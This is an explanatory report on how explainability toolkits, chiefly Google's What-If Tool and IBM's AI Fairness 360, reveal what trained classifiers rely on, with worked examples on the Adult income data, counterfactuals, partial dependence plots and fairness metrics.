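# Explainability toolkits that show developers what a trained classifier relies on

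## What a classifier's decision criteria are and why its developer may not know them

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it may label a photograph "horse" or "no horse", or assign a cancer grade to a tissue sample. The developer collects examples labeled with the correct answers, and an algorithm, rather than the developer, finds a rule that reproduces those answers. The rule can pass every check the developer runs and still depend on something the developer would immediately reject, such as a caption in the corner of the picture. Explainability toolkits are software packages for finding out what the rule depends on. They range from programs in which a developer edits an input and sees how the prediction changes to libraries that compute a number for every pixel.

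### From examples to a decision

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale et al., 2018) defines a classifier as a function that takes a list of features and returns a label. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a person's age or a single pixel. The training algorithm takes examples, each with its features and true label, and returns the function. The developer keeps some examples out of training and runs the function on them to measure its test accuracy, which is the share of outputs that match the true labels.

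Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are numbers (three in the small example below, many millions in a large neural network), step by step so that the model's outputs come closer to the labels. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the goal as minimizing E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the model, X an input, Y its label, ℓ a penalty for a wrong output and E the average over the data. The formula has no term for which features f uses, so f can rely on any pattern that lowers the penalty. The developer picks the type of model, the algorithm and the data but, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, does not typically choose the final parameter values.

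Most classifiers compute a score before they return a class. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes the output as one decision value or probability per class, with a single number sufficing when there are two classes. Take an invented model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year:

score = −8 + 0.04 × age + 0.4 × years of education

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. Someone aged 40 with 13 years of education gets a score of −1.2 and a probability of 0.23. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, the output is "$50,000 or less". With 17 years of education, the score is 0.4, the probability is 0.60 and the output changes to "more than $50,000". The developer can change the threshold without retraining the classifier, and lowering it to 0.2 would change the first result to "more than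 $50,000" too.

### What it means for the output to depend on a feature

In a model this small, anyone can see the dependence in the formula. For larger models, a general test is to change one feature, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses a strict version called the Dummy condition, under which a feature gets zero credit if changing its value never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. A single changed output is enough to prove that the model depends on a feature, but proving independence by trial would require testing every possible combination of feature values.

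A feature can change the score without changing the decision in a given case. In the example, raising the age from 40 to 50 increases the probability from 0.23 to 0.31, which is still below the threshold.

Correlations between features also make it harder to tell what a model relies on. Chen and colleagues trained a model on US health survey records to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, so the model could not use it. They then used two methods to compute feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. One method gave body mass index zero. The other gave it some of the credit because it correlates with features the model does use.

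COMPAS is a commercial model that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model using only those two could produce the same pattern. The objection is sound about what the model computes, but such a model may still affect racial groups unequally. Deleting a sensitive feature also doesn't guarantee that a model stops using the information, because other features may carry it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites a hiring tool at Amazon that picked up gender from the names of all-women colleges. To repair such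 a model, a developer has to know which feature carries the information.

A decision criterion is a pattern in the input that the classifier's output actually depends on. It may be a single feature or a texture spread over thousands of pixels.

### Why good test accuracy does not reveal the criteria

Suppose a developer has 500 photographs of horses and 500 of other things, and 450 of the horse photographs and none of the other 500 carry a photographer's copyright tag. The rule "if there is a tag, output 'horse'; otherwise output 'no horse'" is wrong only on the 50 untagged horses, so its accuracy is 95%. Its accuracy is also about 95% on test photographs held back from the same collection, because they carry tags in the same proportion. If the developer crops out the tags, the rule always outputs "no horse" and is right on half the photographs, the same as random guessing.

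For comparison, a hypothetical rule based on the animal's shape is right on 95% of both tagged and untagged photographs. A hypothetical mixed rule outputs "horse" for every tagged photograph and uses a weaker shape detector, which is right 90% of the time, on the remaining 550.

| Rule | Correct with tags present | Correct with tags removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tag only | 950 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
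| Shape only | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Tag first, then weaker shape detector | 945 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

Nothing in the middle column tells the developer which rule the training algorithm found. The mixed rule is probably the hardest to catch, since it still works tolerably after the tags are gone. Ten times as many photographs with the same share of tags would give the same percentages. (The example is simplified, but a real image classifier did rely on a copyright tag to recognise horses.)

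A feature like the tag, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, is called a shortcut or a spurious correlation. In a simple example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have classified those images by at least three features: shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It did well on new images with the same layout, but when the researchers changed the positions, its performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

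D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations in which training produces a shortcut. In the first, the shortcut carries information that the rest of the input lacks. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they have judged cancerous, and that judgment may use facts that are not in the photograph, so the most accurate rule on such data has to include the ink. In the second, the intended criterion would work equally well, but the data do not determine which rule the algorithm learns. To show this, the group trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, keeping the type of model and the training data fixed while varying arbitrary settings such as the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. The resulting models performed equally well on held-out data but differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.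 An explanation of last month's model may therefore not fit this month's retrained version, even if the two have identical accuracy.

A test set without tags would reveal that the classifier relies on them, but a developer would build one only after suspecting this. Explanation techniques can give the developer a reason to suspect it.

### Three senses of "black box"

People call a model a black box when they do not know its criteria. Zednik, borrowing from philosopher Paul Humphreys, treats a system's opacity as relative to a particular person at a particular time, so one model can be opaque to a customer and clear to an engineer. This ignorance has three causes, which require different remedies.

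A person may not know a classifier's criteria because they have no access to the model. A company that sells predictions can keep its model secret. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes a bank customer who is told only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons. A secret model need not be complicated. Rudin reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than a set of three rules about age and past crimes. Disclosure can help in these cases, as can a technique that doesn't need access to the model's internals.

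A developer may also not know the criteria because the model is unreadable. The developer of a neural network can print every parameter and learn almost nothing, because the parameters interact and, as Zednik notes, an abstract pattern often does not correspond to any single parameter. This is what researchers usually mean by opacity. Müller also allows for "deep opacity", where even experts cannot possibly find out what the criteria are.

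A developer may also not know a classifier's criteria because nobody has looked. Even the three-parameter income model above is a black box to a colleague who runs it and checks only its accuracy. This may be common. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning do not even attempt to build an interpretable model, though it gives no count to support this judgment. The obstacles in such cases are time, skill and habit, which better mathematics would not remove.

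### Ways of recovering the criteria

A developer can avoid the problem by training a glass-box model, which is built so that a person can read its criteria directly from its parts. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, sets of if-then rules and linear models as the recognised kinds, and add that a very deep tree is much harder to follow. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure computes after training.

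Rudin argues against post hoc explanation for serious decisions. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten and the user cannot tell which. This objection applies most to explanations that consist of a second, simpler model. A developer who crops the tag from a photograph and runs the original model again does not rely on a second model. However, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) notes that blanking out part of a tissue image creates something that no real tissue looks like, and the model's response to it can mislead.

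A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Local explanations are easier to understand, but the developer has to choose the right cases to examine. If 45% of the photographs have tags, a random sample of five will include a tagged one about 95% of the time, but if only 1% have tags, the sample will include none about 95% of the time.

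Finally, model-agnostic methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, while others need its internals. Innani and colleagues treat these distinctions as independent, so a post hoc method can be local or global and may or may not need the model's internals.

The number of published techniques is large but attention concentrates on a few. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, went through 30 surveys that together covered more than 100 algorithms, and about 82% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five surveys. The main families are these:

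- Counterfactual methods find a similar input that the model classifies differently.
- Group comparisons measure how decisions or errors differ between, say, men and women.
- Feature-effect plots show how the prediction moves as one feature runs through its range.
- Surrogate methods fit a simple, readable model to the outputs of the complicated one.
- Shapley-value methods divide a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory.
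- Rule methods look for short if-then conditions under which the prediction almost always holds.
- Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the input and record the change in the output.
- Gradient methods use the internals to compute how sensitive the score is to each pixel or word.
- Concept methods check whether the model responds to something a person can name, such as dead tissue.
- Example-based methods explain a prediction by pointing to comparable cases.

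### The Adult income data

Many of these techniques were first publicly demonstrated on the same dataset about Americans. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics prepared it from census records and donated it to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Google's What-If Tool, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and an experiment on how well data scientists interpret explanations all use the data.

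*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the dataset and traces its records to the 1994 Current Population Survey. The table has 48,842 rows and 14 features, including age, sex and race. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000 and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile, so a rule that predicted an income below $50,000 for everyone would be right about three times in four. A standard logistic regression (the type of model in the invented example above) is right 85% of the time overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. The higher scores for these two groups overstate the model's skill, because $50,000 was at the 88th percentile for Black Americans and the 89th for women, so nearly nine in ten people in each group earned less than that.

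Income data are convenient for trying out explanation tools because the features have names, and anyone can form an opinion about whether education should matter to income. This also makes the test an easy one. In tissue images, the features don't come with names, and most people can't judge which ones should matter.

### Five demands on the user

Every route to a model's criteria costs its user something, and the costs differ enough between tools to decide who can use them.

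1. Access to the model. Perturbation methods can run on a vendor's sealed product. Gradient methods need the parameters and the architecture, and some tools also need the training data or the true labels.
2. Programming. InterpretML, the Microsoft toolkit that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduce in *InterpretML*, is a package for the Python language, so its user has to load data and call functions. A point-and-click interface removes some of that work.
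3. Computing time. Some perturbation methods run the model thousands of times to explain a single tissue slide, Innani and colleagues report. One exact calculation that Chen and colleagues analyse goes through every subset of the features: 16,384 subsets for the 14 features of the Adult data, and more than a billion for 30 features.
4. Statistical knowledge. Feature-effect plots typically assume that features vary independently, as Sovrano and colleagues note. On the Adult data such a plot can average in 17-year-olds with doctorates, and a user who does not know this will read too much into the curve.
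5. Knowledge of the subject area. An explanation can show that the edge of a tissue slide influences a cancer grade. It takes someone who knows pathology to say that the edge has no bearing on the disease.

Statistical knowledge and knowledge of the subject often belong to different people. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that data scientists have built explanation tools largely for themselves, while the doctors or energy traders who could recognise an absurd criterion may have little or no training in machine learning. These experts also need time to understand an explanation, and researchers have been slow to measure how much. No study in the literature that Guidotti and colleagues surveyed had tested this.

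## The What-If Tool: changing an input and watching the prediction

The What-If Tool is a free Google program that lets a developer load a trained model and a set of records, change an input and see the effect on the prediction. Before Google released it in September 2018, developers had mostly written one-off code for such questions. This was slow and, as Wexler noted in *The What-If Tool* (2018), made it hard for non-programmers to take part. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe the design and work through an example on the Adult income data in a longer paper, also titled *The What-If Tool*.

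The tool only sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, so it works the same way for a neural network as for a simple formula. It draws each record as a dot, and the user can arrange and colour the dots by any feature or by the model's predictions. In one example, Wexler and colleagues load 500 test records and two models, a neural network and a linear classifier, and plot one model's score against the other's. Dots far from the diagonal represent people on whom the models disagree. The researchers pick one such person, whose income is above $50,000 according to the linear classifier but below it according to the neural network.

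### Editing one record

To edit a record, the user clicks its dot, types a new value for a feature and reruns the model. The tool then shows the new score next to the old one. The person in the example had reported a capital gain (a profit from selling assets such as shares) of $3,411, and the neural network's score was 0.336. Wexler and colleagues changed only the gain, to $20,000. The score rose to 0.991, above the threshold of 0.5, so the prediction changed to "more than $50,000". The linear classifier predicted a high income both before and after the edit.

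This proves that the network depends on capital gain, but it doesn't show how the score changes with the gain. The score doesn't always rise as the gain increases.

The size of the score change also matters, as well as whether the label changed. In the What-If Tool's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a linear classifier gives another person a score of 0.472. Raising this person's age from 42 to 48 moves the score to 0.510, which flips the prediction even though the change is only 0.038. For someone this close to the threshold, many small edits would do the same. The What-If Tool's *Edit a Datapoint* warns that some models don't work properly when a feature is missing, so deleting a value is riskier than changing it.

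### Finding the nearest counterfactual

A user may also want to know what would have to be different for the prediction to change. The tool shows a counterfactual example, a similar input that the model classifies differently. Wexler and colleagues take the term from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter. The tool searches the loaded records that the model puts in a different class and returns the one closest to the selected person's, rather than generating a new one.

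"Closest" requires a distance between records a and b. The tool computes one distance per feature and then combines them:

- For a numeric feature j, the distance is d_j = |a_j − b_j| / s_j, where s_j is the feature's standard deviation (a measure of its spread) across the dataset.
- For a categorical feature, such as occupation, d_j is 0 if the values match. Otherwise it is the probability that two records drawn at random would share a value.
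- The total is either the sum of all the d_j (the L1 distance, which is the default) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 distance).

Under the categorical rule, a difference in a feature adds more to the distance when two random records are more likely to share a value for that feature. Suppose 90% of people in the data come from the United States and the rest come from many other countries. Two random records then share a country about 81% of the time, so a difference in country adds 0.81 to the distance. If occupation has ten equally common values, a difference in occupation adds only 0.1. The search is therefore much more likely to pick a record with a different occupation than one with a different country.

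The choice between L1 and L2 distance can also change which counterfactual the tool picks. Suppose one candidate differs from the selected person only in age, by 1.2 standard deviations, while another differs in three numeric features by 0.5 each. The L1 distances are 1.2 and 1.5, so the tool picks the first candidate. With L2, the distances are 1.2 and about 0.87, so it picks the second. According to the What-If Tool's *Find a Counterfactual*, users who work in a programming notebook can use their own distance function instead. The What-If Tool's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that by default the tool ignores features that are unique to each record.

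Raising the person's capital gain from $3,411 changed the prediction to high income. Yet the neural network's nearest counterfactual, the most similar person with that prediction, is slightly younger, works more hours per week and has a capital gain of $0.

The user can't tell from the counterfactual alone which feature changed the prediction, because three features differ and the longer hours might account for the change. The distance formula may also have helped rank this record first, because a few very large gains inflate the standard deviation of capital gain. If that standard deviation were $7,000, the gap between $3,411 and $0 would count as only about half a standard deviation. To isolate the effect of capital gain, the user has to vary it while holding age and hours fixed.

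### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies. For a numeric feature, the What-If Tool takes one person's record, sets the feature to ten equally spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data, leaves the other features alone and plots the ten scores. For a categorical feature, it tries the most common values and shows the scores as columns. Statisticians usually call a plot for a single record an individual conditional expectation curve, but the What-If Tool uses "partial dependence plot" for this too.

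The global version sets the feature to the same value for everybody and averages the scores. scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, gives the calculation, which for a single feature j is

pd_j(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, x_−j^(i)), summed over the n records,

where f is the model, v is the value to test and x_−j^(i) stands for all the features of record i except j. Take the invented income model from the previous section and a dataset of just two people, with 13 and 17 years of education. With age set to 40 for both, their probabilities are 0.23 and 0.60, an average of 0.42. With age set to 50, they are 0.31 and 0.69, an average of 0.50. The global curve for age therefore rises from 0.42 to 0.50, and each person's own curve is one of the two lines that went into it.

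The linear classifier's curve for capital gain only rises, because the score includes the gain multiplied by one fixed weight, so each extra dollar moves the score in the same direction. The neural network's curve falls between $0 and about $3,000 and then rises. This relationship is non-monotone, meaning that it changes direction. Someone with a gain of $3,411 is near the bottom of the dip, where either increasing or decreasing the gain raises the score. This explains both the edit and the counterfactual.

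The probable cause is that about 90% of the capital gains in the data are exactly zero, while the rest range up to $100,000. The What-If Tool guide *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots* suggests that the network treats zero as a special value that carries no information, a small gain as a sign of low income and a large gain as a sign of high income. This is a hypothesis about how the network works, but the shape of the curve is a direct measurement. The guide leaves the developer to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. A sensible next step would be to group the records by capital gain and check whether people with small gains earn less.

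Averaging can hide a feature's effect. If a feature raises the score for half the people and lowers it equally for the other half, the global curve is flat even though the feature affects everyone's score. The individual curves show these differences, but the average effect can be hard to see in them, so scikit-learn recommends plotting both.

When a model has many features, it is also impractical to analyse every plot, according to *PDPilot*, which presents a tool for ranking and filtering plots. The What-If Tool can sort plots by how much the score varies, which puts the most influential features at the top.

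### Records that could not exist

Changing one feature at a time can produce unrealistic records. In the walkthrough's census data, age and marital status are related, since older people are less likely to have never married and more likely to be widowed. The age plot starts at 17, so to compute a global curve, the tool sets every widowed pensioner's age to 17, runs the model on the altered records and includes the scores in the average. scikit-learn's documentation calls such inputs "absurd data points". Editing a record by hand can also produce them.

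Such records matter because the training data has no examples of what to predict for a widowed 17-year-old with 40 years of work experience. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that predictions in regions without training data depend mostly on how the type of model extrapolates, or extends its pattern beyond the data.

In an extreme case, a table records age twice, in columns A and B. Models with the formulas score = A, score = B and score = 3A − 2B then give every real person the same score, because A always equals B. But the partial dependence curve for column A has a slope of 1 for score = A, 0 for score = B and 3 for score = 3A − 2B. Each curve correctly describes its formula, but the formulas give different scores only when A and B differ, which never happens for real people. A developer can therefore use the curve to learn what the formula computes, but not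 what changes predictions for real people.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this problem into a measurable test. If the curves describe how a model uses its features, then adding up each curve's value for a new person should roughly reproduce the model's output. They prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best approximation of the model among all those that add up one function per feature. This guarantee fails when features depend on each other. On 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, the best method depended on how strongly the features were related. Partial dependence slightly beat SHAP (covered later in this report) where features were independent, but SHAP was ahead on real data with dependent features.

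*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that equally spaced values cause problems even without correlations. For capital gain, ten equally spaced values between $0 and $100,000 are about $11,000 apart, so most of them fall where there are hardly any people, and none falls near $3,411. A curve drawn over that range could miss the dip. The tool lets users narrow the range, but they have to suspect that the curve is missing something.

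*General Pitfalls* tells practitioners to check for dependencies between features before using these methods. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, is stricter and says not to use partial dependence plots at all when features are highly correlated. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) shows that someone could also deliberately manipulate a plot by exploiting the unrealistic records and the averaging. This is more of a worry for an outside auditor than for developers examining their own models.

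The tool's counterfactual search avoids the problem because it only returns records from the data, but these records usually differ in several features at once. Using the two methods together, as in the capital gain example, seems better than relying on either alone.

### Subgroups and thresholds

If the data include the true labels, the tool can also split the records by one or two features, such as sex and race, and show the accuracy and types of error for each group. In the walkthrough, the linear classifier is wrong for about 18% of 5,000 test records. It predicts a high income for 28% of men and 10% of women. This gap doesn't show whether the model uses sex directly, because marital status or working hours could also produce it. To test for direct use, the developer can change only the sex in individual records and rerun the model.

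The user can move the threshold with a slider and watch the errors change. Lowering it produces more false positives (people wrongly predicted to have a high income) and fewer false negatives (people whose high income the model misses). The tool can also choose a threshold from a cost ratio r, which is how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative. If the score p were an exact probability, "high income" would be the better prediction whenever p is above r/(1 + r), which is 0.5 for a ratio of 1 and 0.67 for a ratio of 2. The tool picks the threshold that works best on the loaded records, which in the walkthrough is 0.4 for a ratio of 1 and 0.77 for a ratio of 2. The mismatch suggests that the scores are not exact probabilities on these data, and the walkthrough recommends checking the chosen threshold on a larger test set. The tool can also set a separate threshold for each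 group to satisfy a fairness metric, as the next section describes.

### What users found with it

Wexler and colleagues report three cases in which people learned something new about a model. They built the tool and selected the cases themselves, and they don't say how many other users found nothing. The cases are good evidence that the tool can expose real problems, but they don't show how often it does.

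A machine learning researcher at a large technology company examined a regression model, which predicts a number rather than a class, that was already in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 random test records, edited some by hand, and then looked at the partial dependence plots. The researcher had expected one feature to have a large effect, but its curve was flat for every record viewed. A search of the code revealed a bug that had for some time kept the feature from reaching the model when it served live predictions.

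The curves in this case belonged to single records, so averaging could not have flattened them. They were informative only because the researcher expected the prediction to change, since a flat curve is normal for an irrelevant feature. Sorting the plots by variation would have made these curves harder to notice, because it puts flat curves at the bottom of the list.

In another case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a health measurement from an earlier measurement and the time since then. The older version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted the training data and found that the value to predict was also nearly always higher than the earlier measurement, but only in the older version's data. The code that prepared these data had swapped the first and last measurements. In the engineer's words, "The model was just solving a different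 problem." The swap affected the training, validation and test sets alike, so the error rates looked reasonable and no accuracy check on those test data could have caught the bug. With only the older version to look at, the engineer might not have noticed it.

The remaining case is the closest to this report's subject because it concerns what a classifier learned to rely on. Students at MIT used more than 150,000 records of police stops in Boston from 2011 to 2015 to train a linear classifier to predict whether the officer would search or frisk the person. The inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the time and place, and the officer's name. The students expected age, gender and race to matter, and they did. But for many records, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer and the date and time. The students concluded that the officer's identity, which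 they hadn't planned to study, was the most important feature.

The students could flip many predictions by changing the officer alone, which seems to be good evidence that the model depends on the officer. It is less certain that the officer matters *most*. The students concentrated on records with scores near 0.5, where small changes flip the prediction. The distance formula also favours counterfactuals with a different officer: if 1,000 officers had made equal numbers of stops, two random records would share an officer 0.1% of the time, so a different officer would add just 0.001 to the distance. Even if the officer does matter most to the classifier, the same may not be true of actual police decisions. The classifier is only the students' imitation of those decisions, and an officer's name may partly stand for things the records leave out, such as the officer's assignment.

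*FairSight* (2019) compared its own tool for examining fairness with the What-If Tool. Twenty people, mostly graduate students who knew machine learning, tried both on German credit data after a 25-minute tutorial. On the nine questions that both tools could answer, participants were right 80% of the time with the What-If Tool and 95% with FairSight. The What-If Tool did relatively well on counterfactuals and partial dependence plots. The questions came from FairSight's own framework, which probably helped it. Participants also only had to point to the relevant information on the screen, which is much easier than discovering a flaw nobody has mentioned.

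### Who can use it

Wexler and colleagues first intended the What-If Tool for a broad audience, including data journalists, activists and civil society groups. They developed it over 15 months with feedback from users. Four teams and eight individuals at Google set up an early version with their own models, talked through what they were doing as they explored it, and then used it at work for two to three weeks. Two workshops followed the public release, one with five machine learning novices and one at Harvard with more than 70 people.

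The testing led the What-If Tool's developers to narrow its audience to people with some machine learning experience, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers. The main reason was that users need a trained model and a dataset before they can start, and most journalists and activists have neither. The MIT students got around this by training their own model, but that takes the skills the tool was meant to make unnecessary.

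The What-If Tool doesn't need the model's parameters, but it must be able to run the model on new inputs, so a list of past predictions isn't enough. Inside TensorBoard, the dashboard for Google's TensorFlow library, the tool originally required a running model server and data in a TensorFlow file format, according to TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard*. Version 1.7.0 let the TensorBoard version work with any model that Python code can call, as the notebook version already did. Users therefore need to program to set up the tool, but not to explore the model afterwards.

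Single edits take little computing time, but global plots take more. For global plots of 5,000 records with 14 features and ten values per feature, the tool has to run the model about 700,000 times. The data also have to fit in the browser's memory. The 2019 paper gives the limit on an ordinary laptop as about 100,000 records for tables with 10 to 100 features, or about 2,000 images of 78 by 64 pixels. Version 1.8.0 raised the limit for simple tables to several hundred thousand records. For images, the tool's FAQ gives a limit of a few hundred.

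The tool does much less to reduce the need for statistical knowledge. Many users were seeing partial dependence plots and counterfactuals for the first time, so the developers added a lot of explanatory text to the interface. They also removed a feature that rearranged the dots whenever someone moved a threshold, because users found the movement confusing. The paper's description of the plots does not warn users about impossible records. All three cases also depended on somebody who knew the subject well enough to know what to expect from the data and recognize a strange result.

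### Maintenance and replacement

Google no longer supports the What-If Tool in TensorBoard. The release notes for TensorBoard 2.13 list it as "unsupported" and direct users to the Learning Interpretability Tool to avoid compatibility errors. As of May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the last change to the What-If Tool's code as September 2024. TensorFlow's guide to the tool is still online and doesn't mention that support has ended, so newcomers may well try to install it.

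The replacement, the *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, comes from PAIR, the same Google research group. It began as a tool for language models and now handles text, images and tables. Users can still edit inputs by hand, compare two models and examine subgroups, and can also add components that generate counterfactual examples automatically. PAIR describes it as a research project under active development by a small team. To load their own model, users must write a data loader and a model wrapper in Python, whereas the What-If Tool's TensorBoard version needed little more than an address and a file path once a model server was running.

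## AI Fairness 360: measuring who gets which decision

The What-If Tool shows how a prediction changes when a user edits an input, while AI Fairness 360 measures how often each group of people gets the good outcome and how often the model is wrong about each group. IBM released it as a free Python library in September 2018, the same month as the What-If Tool. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version, which had 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing the gaps those metrics measure.

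Before computing anything, the developer must declare three things. The favourable label is the outcome that benefits the person, such as getting a loan. The protected attribute is the characteristic that divides people into groups, such as sex or race. The privileged group is the one that has historically had an advantage. These choices depend on the data. Bellamy and colleagues treat men as the privileged group in the Adult income data, but women in the COMPAS records, where the favourable label is "did not reoffend".

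### Four measures of a gap

Suppose a lender's classifier approves 30 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men, and the developer declares men the privileged group. Two of the toolkit's metrics use only these approval rates:

- Statistical parity difference is the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's: 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. Zero means equal rates, and a negative value means that the privileged group does better.
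- Disparate impact is the ratio of the same two rates: 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. Here 1 means equal rates.

The same difference in approval rates can correspond to very different ratios. Approving 3 of 100 women and 18 of 100 men gives a difference of −0.15 and a ratio of 0.17. Approving 80 of the women and 95 of the men gives the same difference but a ratio of 0.84.

Two other metrics also need the true labels, in this case whether each applicant would repay. Suppose 40 of the 100 women would repay, and the classifier approves 24 of them and 6 of the other 60. Of the 100 men, 50 would repay, and it approves 40 of them and 5 of the other 50. It still approves 30 women and 45 men in total.

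- Equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, the share of people who would repay that the classifier approves: 24/40 − 40/50 = −0.20.
- Average odds difference is the mean of that figure and the difference in false positive rates, the share of people who would *not* repay that it approves. Both false positive rates are 0.10, so the result is (−0.20 + 0)/2 = −0.10.

The average odds difference can hide a problem because differences of opposite sign cancel out. If the true positive rate were 0.2 lower for women and the false positive rate 0.2 higher, the average would be zero, although the classifier would make both kinds of mistake more often for women. The toolkit also has a variant that averages the absolute values, which would give 0.2.

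Bellamy and colleagues note that no classifier can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. In the Adult training records, for example, the share of women with a high income is about 20 percentage points below the share of men. A classifier that predicted every record correctly would therefore have an equal opportunity difference of zero but a statistical parity difference of about −0.20, and it could bring the second number to zero only by making mistakes. Bellamy and colleagues say that no metric is best in all contexts and leave the choice to people who know the subject. They regard the public dispute over COMPAS between ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind the model, as fundamentally a dispute about which metric is right.

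### Reducing the gap before, during or after training

Four of the nine algorithms change the training data, two change the training procedure and three change the finished model's outputs. A developer's options depend on which of these they can control.

Reweighing, which acts before training, is the easiest to follow. It gives each training record the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label),

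where each P is a share of the records. Suppose the 200 loan decisions above are the training data. The overall approval rate is 37.5%, so if approval had nothing to do with sex, there would be 37.5 approved women instead of 30. Each approved woman therefore gets a weight of 37.5/30 = 1.25 and each approved man 37.5/45 = 0.83. Rejected women get 0.89 and rejected men 1.14. After weighting, both groups have an approval rate of 37.5%. On held-out Adult records, reweighing moved the statistical parity difference between women and men from −0.2021 to −0.0119. These figures describe the weighted records, so a developer still has to train a classifier on such data and measure its predictions.

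Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the classifier's predictions. Reject option classification is applied after training, so it works even on a vendor's model that developers can't inspect or alter. It changes decisions close to the threshold, giving the favourable outcome to the unprivileged group and the unfavourable one to the privileged group.

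Bellamy and colleagues compared the algorithms on the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS data, using 25 random splits of each. On the Adult data with race as the protected attribute, reweighing improved the fairness metrics with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification improved them considerably but significantly reduced accuracy. The results for German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, were much less certain.

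Reject option classification requires each person's group as an input, as do the separate thresholds that the What-If Tool can set. A system can therefore have a statistical parity difference of zero because it uses each person's sex to make decisions.

### Same rates, different criteria

AI Fairness 360 includes a component called an explainer, which explains the metric, not the model. Its text version prints a metric's value in a short sentence. Another version produces output for other programs to read and adds a plain-language definition, the ideal value and the underlying numbers. In the lender's case, the developer would learn from this output that −0.15 is a difference between approval rates and that the ideal is zero, but not why the classifier approved anyone.

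Approval rates for men and women don't show what a classifier relies on. Consider two invented classifiers, each applied to the same 100 women and 100 men. The hours rule approves everyone who works more than 40 hours a week, which includes 30 of the women and 45 of the men. The sex rule approves men with at least 13 years of education and women with at least 16. In each group, 45 people have at least 13 years of education and 30 have at least 16, so the sex rule also approves 30 women and 45 men.

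| | Hours rule | Sex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Men approved | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Disparate impact | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Decisions that change if only the recorded sex changes | 0 of 200 | 30 of 200 |

A developer can't tell the rules apart from the first four rows. Equal opportunity difference and average odds difference might well differ between the rules, since they approve different people, but that wouldn't show which rule uses sex. The last row does show this, using the kind of edit that the What-If Tool makes. When the developer swaps everyone's recorded sex, the sex rule approves 15 more women and rejects 15 men it had approved.

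The two rules also need different repairs. If the developer deletes sex from the inputs, the sex rule has to apply the same education requirement to everyone, and the gap closes. Deleting sex doesn't change the hours rule, which never used it. The developer then has to decide whether a lender should consider working hours at all, which depends on lending and the law.

### Finding where the gap is largest

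Bellamy and colleagues propose narrowing the search with a method they call fine-grained localisation of bias. It computes the metric separately for different values of the protected attribute or another feature, rather than once for the whole dataset, and reports where the metric is worst. The first release did not include this method.

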